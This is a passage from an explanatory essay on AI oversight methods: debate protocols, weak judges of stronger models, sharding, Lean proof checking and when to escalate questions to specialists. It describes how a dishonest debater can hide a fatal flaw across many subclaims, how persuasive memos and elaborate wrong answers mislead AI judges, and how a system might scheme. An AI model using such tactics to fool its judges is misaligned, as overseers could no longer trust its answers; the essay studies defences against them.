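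*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how much of a debate a judge has to inspect. It treats a question as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each take two bits (0s or 1s) and output a single bit. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Any yes-or-no question that a computer can answer about inputs of a fixed length can be written as a circuit, though it may need a huge number of gates.

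In a procedure called cross-examination, the defender writes down the output of every gate. The challenger then gives the number of one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge looks up that gate's two inputs and claimed output and checks them against the gate's rule. If the defender wrote that an AND gate with inputs 1 and 0 produced 1, the challenger wins.

If every output follows from its inputs, the final answer must be right. A defender with a wrong answer must therefore have made a mistake at some gate, or else written a final output that contradicts its own claim, which the challenger can also point out. For a circuit with s gates, the judge needs to inspect at most

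log₂(s) + 3 bits

The logarithm is the number of bits needed to identify the gate, and the other three bits are its two inputs and its output. The total is 29.9 + 3, or about 33 bits, for a billion gates and about 43 bits for a trillion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that no procedure can do much better, because the judge must inspect at least log₂(n) bits if the answer can depend on every one of n input bits. They extend the result to every problem that debate can settle efficiently, including all problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

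The theorem makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the judge never makes a mistake, and that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the challenger always finds an error if there is one. It also assumes that everyone knows the circuit, meaning they agree in advance on exactly which steps lead from the evidence to the answer. That is realistic for adding up invoices, but not for deciding whether a drug is safe for people with kidney disease, where experts may disagree about what the steps are. The researchers list several of these gaps as open problems, and ask whether debates between real language models would need as few checks as the theory predicts.

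### When nobody can find the flaw

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this. In 2020, researchers tested debate with human debaters and judges. They reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses prime numbers as an example. Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two primes of about 300 digits each, and the defender falsely claims that the number is prime. The defender divides the possible values of its smaller factor into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these subclaims is false. A quick test can show that a number isn't prime without revealing its factors, so both debaters know the original claim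 is false. But finding the factors could take longer than either debater has, so neither knows which subclaim is false.

The challenger can only guess, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the right range. If the defender then splits the chosen range into 1,000 smaller ones, the chance of guessing right twice is one in a million. The judge will almost certainly check a small range with no factor in it and reward the lie. This is an extreme form of the conjunction problem that affects special verdicts, because each subclaim is 99.9% likely to be true even though the conclusion is false.

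In this example, the challenger could instead win by showing the judge the quick test. The problem is more serious for questions without such a shortcut, because the judge can't tell an argument whose 1,000 subclaims are all true from one in which a single subclaim is false.

It is unclear how often this would happen in practice. The researcher Beth Barnes, who described the problem in 2020, has since suggested that obfuscated arguments may often be hard to construct, because the debater has to spread the chance of error over many subclaims. That is easy with a list of possible factors but would be harder in a contract dispute where only two clauses could matter.

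Prover-estimator debate is meant to remove the advantage of hiding a flaw. One debater, the prover, splits up the claim as before. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. The prover then has to find a subclaim whose estimate is clearly off. In the example, the estimator could give every range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. A prover with similar computing power can't find the factor either, so it can't show that any estimate is badly wrong.

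The method works only for some arguments. According to *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary of the research, it assumes that an argument doesn't depend on arbitrarily small changes in the estimated probabilities. An argument with 1,000 necessary subclaims does, because it matters a great deal whether each is 99.9% or 100% certain. An honest prover may therefore be unable to win with such an argument. The summary describes the assumption as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. If the assumption fails, a debater still gains nothing by lying, but the judge may not get an answer.

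### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) makes this restriction more precise. In its hypothetical example, an AI system doing social science research claims that a statistical assumption is justified. Everyone agrees to accept the claim if a majority of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. The defender says two thirds of them meet both conditions.

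If the claim is false, at most half of the papers really support it, so the defender has misdescribed at least one sixth of all the papers. These are among the two thirds it listed as supporting the claim. A challenger that picks a paper from that list at random will therefore find a false subclaim with a probability of at least

(1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4

After ten independent picks, the chance of finding at least one misdescribed paper is about 94%. The challenger doesn't need to know in advance which papers the defender misdescribed, so the defender gains nothing by making them hard to find.

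Suppose the defender says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim. One false subclaim would reverse the majority, and the challenger might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, the challenger can object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and the defender then loses.

In a debate with several levels, the chances multiply. If the challenger has a 1 in 4 chance of following an error at each of three levels, it has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim in each run. Repeating the debate about 190 times raises the chance of catching it to 95%. A human answers one question at the end of each run, so this takes about 190 answers, compared with about 970,000 to check everything when there are 99 subclaims at every level. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better on this kind of problem if it can use human judgment only through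 questions and answers.

They consider the restriction natural, because an argument that rests on many uncertain human judgments and fails if one of them is wrong deserves suspicion. But the restriction excludes some important questions. If a field is divided 50 to 49, an honest defender can't win by saying so. It also handles long chains of reasoning badly. If an argument has 99 necessary steps and one is false, checking one step at random finds the false one only 1 time in 99.

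### When the judge is sometimes wrong

These protocols treat the human's final answer as correct. But people may be wrong on a small share of questions, say at most 1%, without anyone knowing which ones. For this case, Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers who first proposed debate, suggests letting the challenger replace up to 1% of the human answers with any answers it chooses. With debaters of unlimited ability, the defender then wins only if its argument would hold up despite any set of mistakes of that size.

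This rules out an argument that depends on a single human answer, since the challenger would overrule that answer. An argument with several separate lines of support could survive. But it is hard to decide which set of questions the 1% should be taken from. Suppose people would be wrong on 10,000 of a million ordinary questions. A debater trained to win might learn to steer every dispute towards those 10,000, making the judge wrong nearly all the time. The rule can also be too strict. Questions about any one disease make up far less than 1% of all the questions people might face, so a challenger could overrule every answer about that disease and defeat even a sound argument.

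Developers can see which questions trained debaters ask people, so they could measure how often people answer them wrongly. They would need correct answers to compare with. They could, for example, give a sample of the questions to teams with more time and expertise and count how often the teams disagree with the original judges.

Even random mistakes by a reviewer can add up over many checks. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a reviewer who accepts a claim after it has passed enough small checks and rejects it as soon as one fails. Adding checks makes a false claim less likely to get through, but it also makes the reviewer more likely to reject a true claim by mistake. Suppose the checks are independent, a false claim passes each one half the time, and the reviewer wrongly fails a true claim on 2% of them. With ten checks, a false claim would get through about 0.1%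 of the time, but the reviewer would reject a true claim about 18% of the time.

| Number of checks | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 98% |
| 5 | 3% | 90% |
| 20 | About 1 in a million | 67% |

Replacing one large check with several small ones is worthwhile if the small checks are easy enough to make up for the extra chances of error. The same paper describes an early experiment, run in 2020 by William Saunders and colleagues, in which this was doubtful. Each judge saw a single step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. A judge who sees only one step may not know what it has to establish.

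### Small questions that still need judgment

Breaking down a claim may produce small questions that are still hard to answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026) considers how people might decide whether a new AI system is safe to release. They would want to know whether it is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues a goal of its own. One subquestion might be how much they can learn about the new system from an experiment on a different model that was deliberately given a flaw for research. A judge can read the whole experiment and still not know the answer, and experts may disagree. If the judge gives the experiment too much weight, every conclusion that depends on it is in doubt.

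Separating such a question from the rest can still help, because it shows the judge where the difficulty is. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, decomposition is useful as long as the subquestions are easier to judge correctly than the original, but nobody knows how often that is true in safety research.

Combining the answers can also be difficult. Most debate protocols combine subclaims by a fixed rule, such as accepting the conclusion if all of them are true. A safety assessment has to combine probabilities that may all depend on the same assumption. Suppose a system initially seems as likely to be dangerous as safe, and ten research papers each halve the odds that it is dangerous. If the papers are independent, the probability of danger falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that a shared assumption is wrong and the papers provide no evidence, the probability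 is about 5%, roughly fifty times as high. A judge could assess each paper correctly and still approve a system that is much too risky.

### Critiques as something to check

Two studies from 2026 used AI models as judges, which let researchers test decomposition on far more cases than they could with people. In the first, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved a problem and argued for its solution. A second copy of the strong model acted as a critic and said whether it agreed. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem, then judged whether the solution was right. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles. The researchers compared this setup with open consultancy, which has no critic.

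Researchers measured how well judges recognised both right and wrong solutions, on a scale from 0 to 100. They also reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict, to see whether it had worked anything out for itself.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic | Judge did its own checking, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
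| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

The critic helped in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. The gain in the first pairing shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions. Where the critic helped, it mainly made judges less likely to approve wrong solutions, which is the more harmful kind of mistake in training.

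Elasky and colleagues conclude that for a critic to help, it must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must try to verify the criticism rather than summarise it as testimony. If a critic says that a program fails when its input is an empty list, the judge can check by working through the program with that input. A judge that only notes the critic's disagreement must, like Hand's jurors, choose between conflicting claims without checking them.

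The evidence for these conditions is limited. The experiment had only five pairings, and neither condition held in the two that didn't benefit, so it can't show which condition mattered. But the advice to make criticism specific enough to check also fits the results with human judges.

Rebuttals added almost nothing. In the pairings that benefited, judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who also saw rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. Replacing the critic with a second adviser who defended its own solution didn't help on the programming tasks either. One independent critique may be enough for a single verdict on this kind of problem. The study didn't test whether longer debates are useful for training models.

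### Twenty-two questions, one at a time

The other study, *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation* (Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi, 2026), tested whether a judge does better with fewer questions at once. In the paper, "sharding" means dividing a list of questions among separate runs of the same model. Each run sees all the evidence but answers only some of the questions.

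One of their tests used reports of 187 clinical trials. To assess whether a trial's methods could have biased its results, medical researchers answer 22 standard questions, such as whether patients were assigned to treatments at random. The test measured how well the models' answers agreed with those of experts using kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

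| Judge | All 22 questions together | Divided into smaller groups |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 (weakest) | 0.340 | 0.416 with one question at a time |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.470 | 0.435 to 0.467, depending on group size |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.405 | 0.372 to 0.422, depending on group size |

Haiku improved steadily as the groups of questions became smaller. Giving it more computation to answer all 22 questions together made no difference, so its difficulty seems to have been the number of questions. Dividing the list didn't help the two stronger models, which could already handle 22 questions.

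None of the models agreed closely with the experts, even when they answered one question at a time. Dividing a list can stop a judge from skipping questions, but it doesn't supply the knowledge needed to answer them. These questions were also separate from the start, so the test provides little evidence about whether a judge could divide a single hard question into parts.

Stronger models benefited from grading the criteria in separate groups when the list was longer. Opus 4.8 graded an attempt to reproduce a piece of AI research against 116 criteria, and dividing them raised its agreement with experts from 0.604 to 0.789. In one comparison, grading in groups of 32 criteria produced a higher kappa (0.86) than grading one criterion at a time (0.73), which also used about 23 times as much input. Breaking individual criteria into smaller parts usually left accuracy unchanged or lowered it.

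Sharding also gave limited protection against persuasion. In a test on legal documents, Opus 4.8 accepted 33% of the criteria that lawyers had judged unmet. When the work came with a memo arguing that it met every criterion, this rose to 51%. Sharding lowered it to 40%, and adding an opponent who argued that each criterion was unmet lowered it to 16%. A judge with a short list examines each item, but it still hears only one side unless somebody presents the other. However, the opponent also led judges to reject criteria that the work did meet. They rejected between 24% and 31% of these when the researchers let the author rewrite the memo over five rounds.

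Akinwande and colleagues did not test people. A human rater's limit could be well below or above 22 questions, and it probably depends on how hard the questions are. A developer could find the limit the same way, by giving raters lists of different lengths and comparing their answers with specialists' answers.

### When a machine checks every step

Every step of a mathematical proof has to be right, so checking a random sample of steps is a poor way to judge one. A computer can check every step if someone writes the proof in a suitable language. The mathematician Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Formal proofs used to take years of work. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to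 stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

One example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language for formal proofs. Reading it at one line per second without stopping would take more than six months.

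In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain Lean's tools and its main library, Mathlib, certified the Lean proof of the hypothesis as correct. Dozens of people had run the code successfully, and several independently written programs had checked the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the main theorems relied on only three standard axioms. The axioms need checking because a proof could use an extra one to assume what it was supposed to prove.

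These checks establish that the proof proves the formal statement it begins with. People still have to confirm that this statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025), published 16 months before the proof, included a formal statement of the hypothesis, so nobody had tailored it to Alpöge's argument. Experts in both Lean and number theory had already examined the version in Mathlib, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that version.

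It takes a specialist to do this well, even when the statement is short. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. It states that for any natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3,

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This statement is false, although it looks right. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and the two sides are equal when a, b and c are all 0. Anyone can see that 0 + 0 = 0 once somebody points out this case, but a reader who doesn't know how Lean defines natural numbers would have no reason to try 0.

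That mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If the formal version covered only the case where n is 4, which Fermat proved, a computer would accept a correct proof of it, and people might believe the whole theorem had been checked.

Some statements are too long to check at a glance. The Xena post mentions a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib. A formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a major theorem, relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in a library written by AI. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. The best evidence that these definitions are right is that the proof works, since a wrong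 definition would probably have made the theorem false.

A formal proof can also be correct but prove something other than the claim people care about. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, of which 290 came with Lean code. According to the same post, in about 38 of those the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said the code covered the main results, but a lay judge who knew only that "the proof is checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that it did.

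Formal proof therefore leaves people with a much smaller question, but answering it is harder for a lay judge than looking at an invoice. It also works only for claims that someone can state exactly. A company could define exactly what it means for a program never to delete a file outside a certain folder, but nobody could define what it means for a drug's benefits to justify its risks until people had agreed how much risk is acceptable.

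## What specialists add, and when to send them a question

Lay judges can't answer some questions even after someone has split a claim into small parts. A reader who doesn't know how Lean treats zero can't tell whether a two-line theorem is right, and a juror who has never designed a study may not know whether a control group was suitable. Courts and reformers have devised several ways to bring in specialists for such questions, and some leave more to lay people than others.

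| Arrangement | What specialists do | What lay judges still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Screening by the judge | Testify for one side, if the judge finds their methods reliable | Which of the admitted experts to believe |
| Court-appointed expert | Testify as a witness neither side chose | Whether to accept that testimony |
| Special jury | Decide the facts as jurors | None of the facts |
| Science court | Publish findings on disputed facts | What to do about them |

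### Screening, neutral experts and special juries

In Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for their children's birth defects. Until then, many courts had asked only whether an expert's field generally accepted the method used. The Supreme Court told federal judges to decide for themselves whether the method was reliable. It suggested they consider whether the theory can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the technique gives wrong results, whether standards control its use, and how widely the field accepts it. If the judge admits the testimony, the jury may still reject it.

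Screening can keep out misleading experts whose errors jurors would be least able to detect. But a judge who screens a toxicologist usually has no expertise in toxicology. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who disagreed with part of the decision, worried that it would require judges to become "amateur scientists". Mistakes in screening can also be hard to correct. If the judge wrongly excludes a plaintiff's only expert on causation, the plaintiff will probably lose without a trial.

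A federal judge can also appoint an expert, whom both sides may question. This is the closest American courts come to Hand's tribunal, though the jury does not have to accept what the expert says. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer, who was managing thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants, appointed four scientists from different fields to review the research. Two years later, they reported that the research did not show that the implants caused diseases of the immune system or connective tissue.

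Judges seldom use this power. When Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging surveyed federal trial judges for a report published in 1993, only about a fifth had ever appointed an expert. Many saved the power for unusual cases and were reluctant to interfere with how the two sides presented their evidence. Jurors may also treat a neutral expert's opinion as final, whereas hearing two hired experts disagree at least shows them that there is a dispute. Neutrality is also hard to guarantee. Lawyers for the women with implants objected that one of Pointer's four scientists had financial dealings with a manufacturer, but he stayed on the panel.

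A special jury gives specialists the decision itself. A Delaware law of 1987 lets state judges order one in a complex civil case if either side asks. *Use Specialized Juries in AI Litigation*, by the law professor Kevin Frazier in The Regulatory Review, proposes such juries for lawsuits about AI. Frazier notes that in 1394 a jury of cooks and fishmongers tried a man accused of selling bad food. He thinks AI cases are likely to meet all of the Third Circuit's criteria for complexity, partly because every issue may require an understanding of the same model. One of his examples, a libel suit against OpenAI, raised the questions of why chatbots invent false statements and whether anyone can prevent it.

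A jury of AI engineers would understand that question better than most juries. But a libel case can also depend on whether readers would have believed the statement and how much it hurt the person it described, and engineers are no better than other jurors at judging that. Many of the people who know most about chatbots also work for the companies that build them, or for their competitors. Two union officials convicted of extortion made a similar complaint about New York's special juries, arguing that they left out ordinary workers and convicted too readily. The Supreme Court rejected their appeal in 1947 by five votes to four.

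### The science court

Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist and engineer, proposed in 1967 that an institution of scientists should settle the factual side of public controversies and leave the rest to politics. In 1976, a presidential advisory group developed his idea into a plan for a "science court". Scientists on each side of a controversy would list the facts they thought important, and their opponents would accept or challenge each one. A panel of scientists from neighbouring fields, with no stake in the outcome, would hear arguments about the disputed facts and publish its conclusions. For example, the panel might say how many cancers a pesticide would cause, but it would not recommend a ban.

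Critics doubted that anyone could separate facts from values so cleanly. Suppose a panel thinks a food additive is 90% likely to be harmless. The additive saves consumers $1 million a year, but would cause $50 million of harm a year if it were dangerous. The expected harm is 10% of $50 million, or $5 million a year, so a government that weighs savings and harm equally should ban the additive even though it is probably harmless. If the panel announces only that the additive is "not known to be harmful", it has in effect decided how much risk the public should accept. A panel can reduce this problem by publishing its probabilities, but it still has to choose which harms to investigate.

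The choice of questions mattered in Minnesota in the late 1970s, when farmers were protesting a high-voltage power line. Governor Rudy Perpich offered a science court on the line's health effects. Many of the farmers also wanted to argue about whether the state needed the line and why it should cross their land, and the plan collapsed. Even a correct finding by a panel that the line was safe would not have answered those questions.

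Choosing the panel is also difficult, because the scientists who know most about a controversy have often taken a side or earn their living from the technology, while scientists from neighbouring fields may miss what an insider would notice. A panel of scientists also lacks the public legitimacy of a jury of citizens. These objections are strongest when specialists rule on a whole controversy, and much weaker when a specialist answers a narrow question, such as whether researchers calculated an error rate correctly, and publishes the reasons.

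### How reliable specialists are

Screening depends on judges recognising a sound method. In 2001 Sophia Gatowski and colleagues published a survey of 400 state trial judges about the Daubert criteria. Most could explain peer review (71%) and general acceptance (82%), which a layperson can often check by asking around. Only 6% showed a clear understanding of what it means for a theory to be testable, and only 4% of what an error rate is. The judges had no lawyers to brief them, so they may do better in real cases. But Hans cites a finding that only 7.35% of federal judges majored in science or technology.

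In an experiment published in 2000, Margaret Bull Kovera and Bradley McAuliff gave Florida judges a description of a psychological study with either a sound design or a serious flaw, such as a missing control group. The flaws made no significant difference to whether the judges would have admitted the evidence. Legal expertise therefore seems to give judges little help in evaluating scientific methods.

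People with the right expertise also make many mistakes. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in research reports written by AI. The specialists had proposed the questions for these reports, in areas where each had published as a first author. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and the specialists got 60.8% of these right. The researchers had planted errors in four out of five test claims, so the specialists must have misjudged nearly a quarter of the faulty claims even if they misjudged every sound one.

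The specialists did much better when they had an argument to assess. In later rounds, AI models challenged the existing labels and supplied evidence, and the specialists decided whether to change them. After four rounds, their accuracy on the test claims had reached 90.9%. By then they had spent longer on the claims and the models had become stronger, so we can't attribute the improvement to the procedure alone. The procedure also misses errors that the specialist and the model share, because nobody re-examines those claims.

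*EduPanel* (2026) reports a less encouraging test, in which experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts objected to 44% of the errors the researchers had planted and to 10% of the correct ratings. They seldom changed their own scores after seeing the AI system's, whether those were right or wrong.

On some questions, nobody can say for certain which answer is right. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied one such question: which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals written by an AI model. Four of them scored each proposal alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores.

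The published test contains 92 pairs of proposals. In each, one researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale and was strongly confident after the discussion. Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers would agree with that researcher 77% of the time, based on sampled scores from the two researchers who had not talked to them. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The best AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the first researcher 60% of the time.

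The 77% applies only to the clearest cases. Before the discussions, researchers agreed on 53% of comparisons, hardly better than a coin toss. Discussion didn't raise agreement overall, which was 49% afterwards. Baig and colleagues report that it rose to 68% only where a researcher was strongly confident, which was less than a fifth of the comparisons. A commenter on the version of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, so careful specialists might agree more often. Even then, agreement would not show that they were right, because nobody has carried out the proposals to see which succeed.

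Feedback may explain why specialists are more reliable in some subjects than in others. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the company Forum AI, cites research showing that expert intuition works well when a subject has stable patterns and experts practise for a long time with feedback. An anaesthetist learns within minutes whether a dose was right, but a researcher who chooses between two proposals may wait years for a result and never learn what the rejected one would have produced. Forum AI has a commercial interest in expert evaluation, but the research on feedback is older and independent of the company.

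### A rule for escalation

Specialists are expensive, so a developer needs to know when one is worth the money. Passing a question from a cheaper judge to a more expert one, known as escalation, is worthwhile when

(lay judge's chance of error − specialist's chance of error) × cost of an error > specialist's fee

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives the same condition for a program that can pay to consult an expert. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists needed about three hours per paper to assess reviews of research in their field. At an assumed $100 an hour, the specialist's fee would be $300 per paper. The table applies the rule with that fee and invented error rates.

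| Question | Lay error | Specialist error | Cost of an error | Expected saving | Escalate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a quotation appear in its source? | 1% | 1% | $50,000 | $0 | No |
| Was the control group suitable, in a study that will guide treatment? | 30% | 10% | $10,000 | $2,000 | Yes |
| Was the control group suitable, in a study for a school essay? | 30% | 10% | $500 | $100 | No |
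| Which of two research plans will prove more useful? | 45% | 43% | $10,000 | $200 | No |

The question about the research plans is the hardest in the table, but a specialist would barely improve the answer. Difficulty alone is a poor reason to send a question to a specialist. The $300 would be better spent on breaking the question down or on a small trial of both plans.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a simpler version of the rule for an AI agent that can either act on its own prediction or ask a person. They treat the person's answer as correct, so the agent should ask whenever its chance of being right is below

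1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error)

If an error costs four times as much as asking, the threshold is 75%. With a $300 fee and a $10,000 error, it is 97%. It falls to 92% if the specialist is wrong 5% of the time, because asking then saves less. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) allows for reviewers' errors in a similar way. It also proves that someone limited to a fixed number of reviews should use them on the questions with the largest expected saving. A fairly confident answer about a drug dose could therefore be reviewed before a very doubtful one about a book's publication date.

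### Errors made with confidence

To use the rule, somebody must estimate the lay judge's chance of error on a particular question. The judge's own confidence is the obvious estimate, but it is unreliable because a clever argument can make a judge confident in a wrong answer. Suppose such an argument leaves a judge 99% sure. The chance of error then appears to be 1%, so if an error costs $10,000, a specialist's check could save at most $100 on average. If the check costs $300, someone following the rule would not send the question to the specialist, who would have noticed the mistake.

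Two studies from 2026 show when a judge's confidence is a good guide to which questions need a specialist, and when it isn't. Both used a cheap AI model called Jev as the first judge. Jev gives a probability for each possible verdict but no explanation. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) accepted Jev's verdict if its confidence was at least 90%, and otherwise asked GPT-6 Astra, a much more expensive model from OpenAI. On 1,610 comparisons between two answers, they sent 31.5% of the cases to GPT-6 Astra, including 85% of those Jev got wrong. The two models together were right 93.4% of the time, against 92.5% for GPT-6 Astra alone, and cost 41% as much.

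Those results depended on Jev being unsure when it was wrong. This was less reliable when the wrong answer was more elaborately written than the right one. In those comparisons, Jev was wrong on 7.9% of the verdicts it gave with at least 90% confidence, compared with 1.5% when the right answer was the more elaborate one. On another task, where Jev had to spot false statements in general answers without a reference text, it agreed with the human labels only 53.5% of the time, but its average confidence was 91%. No confidence threshold would have separated its errors from its correct verdicts.

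The first failure is particularly worrying for training. A developer who rewards an AI system whenever Jev prefers its answer would reward elaborate wrong answers, and sending the doubtful cases to specialists would miss many of these answers.

Escalation also needs a second judge that is right where the first is wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev with three general-purpose language models on tasks such as grading essays and chatbot replies. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, the other models repeated Jev's answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with 50.3% expected if their errors had been independent. Escalating Jev's doubtful verdicts to one of these models gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when the researchers chose the threshold for escalation with hindsight.

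Some of these may not have been clear errors, because the human raters disagreed on most of the cases that several of them had scored. The type of question also matters. Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 corrected 60 of Jev's 75 errors on difficult problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. A stronger model can solve a calculation that a weaker one got wrong, but it may judge essays by the same mistaken standards.

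Carro and colleagues also found that human judges' confidence is only a rough guide to their accuracy, so a developer needs to send some confident answers to a specialist. Suppose that a lay judge is 99% sure of each of 1,000 answers, that an error costs $10,000 and that a specialist who never errs charges $300 per answer. If the judge's confidence were accurate, each check would save only $100 on average, so none would be worthwhile. But the developer has a specialist check 100 of the answers at random, and 5 are wrong. The best estimate of the error rate is now 5%, so each further check would save about $500 on average, which is enough to justify checking the rest.

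The audit costs $30,000, and after 100 checks the true error rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes a more systematic approach, *selective auditing*, which reviews as few decisions as possible while keeping the share of AI errors that escape review below a chosen limit. The limit covers only errors that the reviewer can recognise.

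### Who decides that a question is too hard

An AI system could decide when to ask for help, but DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that models differ widely in when they do so. They told eight models how accurate their predictions were likely to be and recorded when the models chose to ask a person. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini asked about half the time when told its accuracy was 53%, while GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same company, asked that often when told its accuracy was 91%. The researchers also estimated the models' confidence in their own accuracy without this information and found it too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case.

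Training can improve a model's decisions about when to escalate. After DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained one model to write out the expected costs before deciding, it followed the rule almost perfectly, even on a kind of task it had not seen in training. But it still had to be told how accurate its prediction was. Without that figure it made one up, and only about 84% of its decisions were right.

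Lay judges have the same problem, since they may not know enough to recognise what they are missing. Specialists would recognise it, but they would have to read every question first, which could take nearly as much work as answering them all. Handing over a question can also affect the person who receives it. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites research by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who knew that an AI model had declined to answer missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians working without a model.

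Another option is to assign questions by type in advance, as the Supreme Court did when it gave the interpretation of patent claims to judges in Markman. A developer could send every question about the design of a medical study to a specialist, however sure the lay judge feels. This catches errors the lay judge is confident about, but the developer pays some unnecessary fees when the answer is obvious. It works best when the types are easy to recognise, because otherwise somebody has to judge each question's type.

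The opposing side could also ask for a specialist. Delaware's law lets either party request a special jury and makes that party pay for it, at least initially. In an AI debate, the loser could appeal to a specialist and lose some reward if the appeal failed. If a successful appeal gains the debater 3 points and a failed one loses 1, appealing raises its expected reward whenever the chance of success is above 25%. A debater that knows the judge has accepted a false argument would then appeal, even if the judge is certain. None of the experiments described here tested this, and it wouldn't help if the debater had missed the flaw too, as the defence did in Lempert's asbestos case.

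### Six questions about a clinical trial

In an invented example, an AI report tells a clinic that a clinical trial supports a new treatment for depression and that the clinic should offer it. The trial assigned 600 patients at random, half to the new treatment and half to the standard one. According to the report, 60% of patients improved on the new treatment and 50% on the standard one. The clinic could divide the report's claim as follows.

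| Question | Who answers it | What "no" would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Do the report's figures match the published paper? | A lay judge with both documents | The report is wrong, though the trial may be sound |
| 2. Did the researchers register this main outcome before the trial? | A lay judge with the public register | The researchers may have picked their best result |
| 3. Did the trial compare similar groups from start to finish? | A specialist in trial methods | The trial does not support the treatment |
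| 4. Is the difference too large to put down to chance? | A statistician | The trial is inconclusive |
| 5. Do the trial's patients resemble the clinic's? | A psychiatrist | The result may not apply at this clinic |
| 6. Is the benefit worth the side effects and the cost? | Patients and the clinic's managers, once they have the facts | The clinic should not offer the treatment, even if it works |

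The lay judge should start with the first two questions because they are cheap. If the figures don't match, the clinic can reject the report without paying anyone else. If they do match and the researchers registered the outcome in advance, the lay judge still hasn't considered who was missing from the results, and might feel confident in the report too soon.

| | New treatment | Standard treatment |
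|---|---|---|
| Patients who started | 300 | 300 |
| Patients who finished | 200 | 280 |
| Patients who finished and improved | 120 | 140 |
| Improved, as a share of those who finished | 60% | 50% |
| Improved, as a share of those who started | 40% | 47% |

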